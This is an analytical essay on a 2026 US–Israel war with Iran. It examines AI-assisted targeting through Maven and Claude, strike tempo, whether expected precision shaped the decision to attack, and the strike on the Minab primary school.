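On 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of strikes across Iran, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain then attacked Iran. In March, Israel and the Lebanese group Hezbollah resumed their war, and Israel began occupying southern Lebanon.

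The main American campaign lasted 38 days. The truces since then have been short. According to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026), neither of the two major diplomatic efforts had produced a lasting agreement by August.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Pakistan brokers a two-week ceasefire |
| Mid-April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iran |
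| 7 May | American aircraft strike southern Iran and Tehran after Iran targets US warships |
| 17 June | The two governments sign a memorandum to end the war |
| 27–28 June | They trade strikes after an attack on a cargo ship, then renew the ceasefire |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after Iranian attacks on ships in the strait |
| August | Another truce |
| 1 September | A bomb, probably American, kills five people at a wedding in Kuhestak |
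| September–October | Iran's Houthi allies launch an offensive in Yemen and attack Saudi Arabia |

On 11 July Trump declared the June ceasefire over but said that talks would go on (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). By mid-November the talks had frozen, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026). CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that, as of 3 December, the US blockade had turned back 163 ships and the Houthis were fighting Saudi-backed forces in Yemen. Iran claimed that mines had set several tankers on fire that week.

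Counts of the dead in Iran range from 3,375, by the UN's humanitarian office, to 7,650, by the Kurdish rights group Hengaw. Lebanon's health ministry counts 4,386 dead there. Iranian strikes have killed 26 people in Israel. At least 13 American service members died in the first 40 days, six of them in one Iranian drone attack in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* calls that attack the deadliest on US forces in the war. Precise weapons can spare crews from flying over the target, but they did not protect soldiers at a base that Iran could reach.

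### Which forces used AI, and how fast

The main American system is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone footage and Palantir has since rebuilt. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the fullest account. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It then picks the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a route and a munition. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders could then ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, ranked by importance, and the system could read damage reports and write a new list within minutes. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that Israel's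 forces also use Maven.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He did not say that AI chose targets. A day later, at Palantir's own conference, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a more enthusiastic description, in which an officer clicks from target to attack on one screen. Stanley is an official, but he was speaking at a sales event, and nobody has published figures that could be used to check his claim. It would help to know how many targets Maven proposed, how many of them officers rejected, and how many turned out to be wrong.

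The pace of the strikes is better documented. Klare cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, including 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Officials told Bloomberg that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The two numbers are close, but that doesn't mean AI chose everything American forces hit that day. Most fixed bases had been in American databases for years, and software that ranks an existing list could easily get credit for "suggesting" the targets on it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets.

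A high pace of strikes does not require AI. In 2003 the American-led coalition flew about 1,700 sorties on the heaviest opening day of the Iraq war. Maven probably reduced the staff time needed for each strike and lengthened the time forces can keep striking after they use up the targets they prepared in advance.

Maven's accuracy in Iran is not public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then, and the figures cover only image recognition, which is one part of what Maven did in Iran.

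### Did expected precision enter the decision to attack?

Leaders rarely cite the quality of their weapons as a reason for going to war, so the evidence is indirect, and the best of it concerns the killing of leaders. In early 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, urged Trump to join a strike aimed at Iran's leadership, and Israeli intelligence was reportedly a decisive factor in Trump's agreement. Such a plan makes sense only if the attackers expect to know which building a leader will be in and to hit it, so in that sense expected precision did enter the decision. It is not known whether AI contributed to that expectation.

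Trump also talks like someone who thinks force is easy to control. On 3 December he wrote "We could end it very quickly", after boasting that the United States had won the war in Venezuela in one day. He was referring to the January raid that seized Venezuela's president, eight weeks before the attack on Iran. His words express the confidence Park attributes to leaders with precise weapons. But he wrote them nine months into the war, while defending his defence secretary, so they are weak evidence of what he believed in February.

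There is more evidence for the other explanations. Netanyahu said in June 2025 that he had ordered preparations the previous November, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, because he expected Iran to rush for a bomb once its network of allies had broken. He did not mention better weapons in that statement. Israel had also destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence in October 2024, so both governments could expect to lose few aircraft, whatever software they used.

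Timing can't separate these causes, because Claude joined Maven within weeks of the Israeli raid on the air defences. American history helps a little more. The United States has had bombs designed for places like Fordow, and a bomber to carry them, since the early 2010s, but did not use them during two presidencies and Trump's first term. It could therefore have struck the nuclear sites precisely for more than a decade before it did. The new conditions in 2025 were that Iran was exposed, an Israeli campaign was already under way, and the president was willing to join it.

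How much a lower cost of war could matter also depends on the attacker's real motive. In Fearon's model of a government that attacks because a rival is about to grow stronger, the cost of war barely affects the decision. If Israel struck in 2025 mainly from fear of an Iranian bomb, better weapons would have changed little. The evidence for that motive is weaker for the American decision in 2026. Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme, then told Congress in February 2026 that Iran had restarted it and was building missiles that could reach the United States. US intelligence agencies reported that Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles. However, inspectors could not get into the bombed sites, and Iran reportedly had highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex that the bombs had not damaged, so it was unclear how far the programme had got.

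The administration gave other reasons too, including regime change, Iran's oil, and its massacre of protesters that winter. Critics suggested that Trump wanted to distract voters from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They have offered no evidence beyond the timing, and the war helped his party lose Congress in November. The day before the June 2025 attack, Netanyahu's coalition defeated an opposition bill to dissolve parliament by only 61 votes to 53, but by his own account planning had begun seven months earlier.

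The 2026 war was also very different from the cheap drone raid on a fuel depot. The United States spent two months moving bombers and warships in its largest military build-up in the region since 2003, and the Pentagon puts the war's cost at $48.3 billion by November. The low cost of force therefore does not explain the decision to go to war. AI probably influenced the size of the campaign more than whether it happened.

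Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire in April 2024, October 2024, June 2025 and from February 2026. Each round was larger than the one before, a pattern that resembles the Indian record from 2016 to 2025. Every earlier round had ended within days, which gave Israeli and American leaders a reason to expect the next one to do the same. Each round also destroyed Iranian defences, which made the next attack less dangerous for the attacker. The leaders' confidence and Iran's weakness grew together, and four rounds are too few to tell which contributed more to the escalation.

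### A limited war by some measures

The June 2025 war stayed limited in length, area and, on the American side, aims. If no further strikes had followed, it would be the best modern case for precise force that achieves something and then stops.

The 2026 war has been limited mainly in that nobody has used nuclear weapons. Its aims have not been limited, since the campaign killed Iran's head of state and regime change is among its stated purposes. Iran had little reason to hold back because its government was under direct attack. Fighting has reached Lebanon, Iraq, Yemen and most of the Gulf. Iran's attacks on Gulf states were largely uncrewed, but they still brought four more governments into the war against it. Lin-Greenberg expects drone attacks to provoke milder responses than crewed ones. These attacks hit cities, airports and oil installations, and that appears to have mattered more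 to the victims than whether the aircraft had pilots.

The planners' private expectations are not public, but their stated goals changed. By the summer, American aims had narrowed to nuclear negotiations and reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The strait had been open on 27 February, before the war, and the need to fight to reopen it shows that the United States had lost control of part of the conflict.

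Iran did much of this with mines and attacks on merchant ships, both old and cheap methods. American forces could find and hit hundreds of targets a day but still could not persuade insurers and captains that the strait was safe. In Fearon's terms, better targeting reduced the attackers' losses in the air but not the losses Iran could inflict elsewhere. If the attackers considered only their losses in the air when they decided to go to war, they underestimated their total losses.

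### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles flew to their programmed locations. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found that the school was one of several buildings hit in a precision strike on the neighbouring complex belonging to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

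Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reports more than 150 killed, including 120 to 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. All agree that most of the victims were children.

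The building had once been part of the base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post found that they had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and logged it, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Officers reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the building's database entry, The Decoder reports.

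No release of the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike has been reported. Officials told reporters in early March that a preliminary review pointed to American responsibility, and one of them told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and in May the command's chief said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were holding it back until after the November elections (recounted in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

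What is known of its contents comes from leaks. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the fullest of them, a Bloomberg investigation from September, and the headline goes well beyond the summary beneath it. Officials described old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on Maven under time pressure. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of those officials looked at the Minab site. (Had that one person tried to check all 1,000 of the first day's targets without sleeping, each would have had 86 seconds.)

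Whether AI was involved depends on what counts as involvement. It did not steer the missiles or mistake a playground for a barracks, because the wrong label was in the database years before Claude existed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Klare, however, says that Central Command's preliminary assessment placed the school on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised properly. Both could be true, since software that drew on the bad entry would have passed the existing error along faster.

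The leaks conflict on whether the system gave a warning. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and that it did not. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about old data and that officers ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Ignoring an alert would be a failure of command, whereas relying on one that never came would be automation bias and a stronger argument that AI contributed to the deaths. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the check was possible before.

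Two other strikes help distinguish kinds of error. On the same day as the Minab strike, a missile hit a sports hall in Lamerd and killed 21 civilians. The Pentagon denies responsibility, though weapons experts say the damage fits an American missile. At Kuhestak in September, six weapons were aimed at a communications site and one missed, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026). More accurate guidance might have saved the people at the wedding it hit. It would not have helped at Minab, where a less accurate missile might have spared some of the children.

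The strike on the school in Minab had no measurable effect on escalation. The opening strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran was firing missiles across the region the same day. It is hard to identify any response that Iran held back until it learned about the school. The strike did damage American standing. In the House of Representatives, 121 members demanded an explanation within two weeks. World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026) reports that in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Denial did not help Washington, since Iran had every reason to publicise the funerals.

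The same mistake would be less likely in a small raid but far more dangerous. Suppose that one target entry in 5,000 is really a school (an invented rate). A campaign against 13,000 targets would then have a 93% chance of hitting at least one school, while a raid on nine sites, like India's in May 2025, would have a chance of about one in 550. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days partly because each government could tell its public that the damage was bearable. If the raid had killed 120 children on the first night, Pakistan's government would have found it very hard to accept a ceasefire that week.
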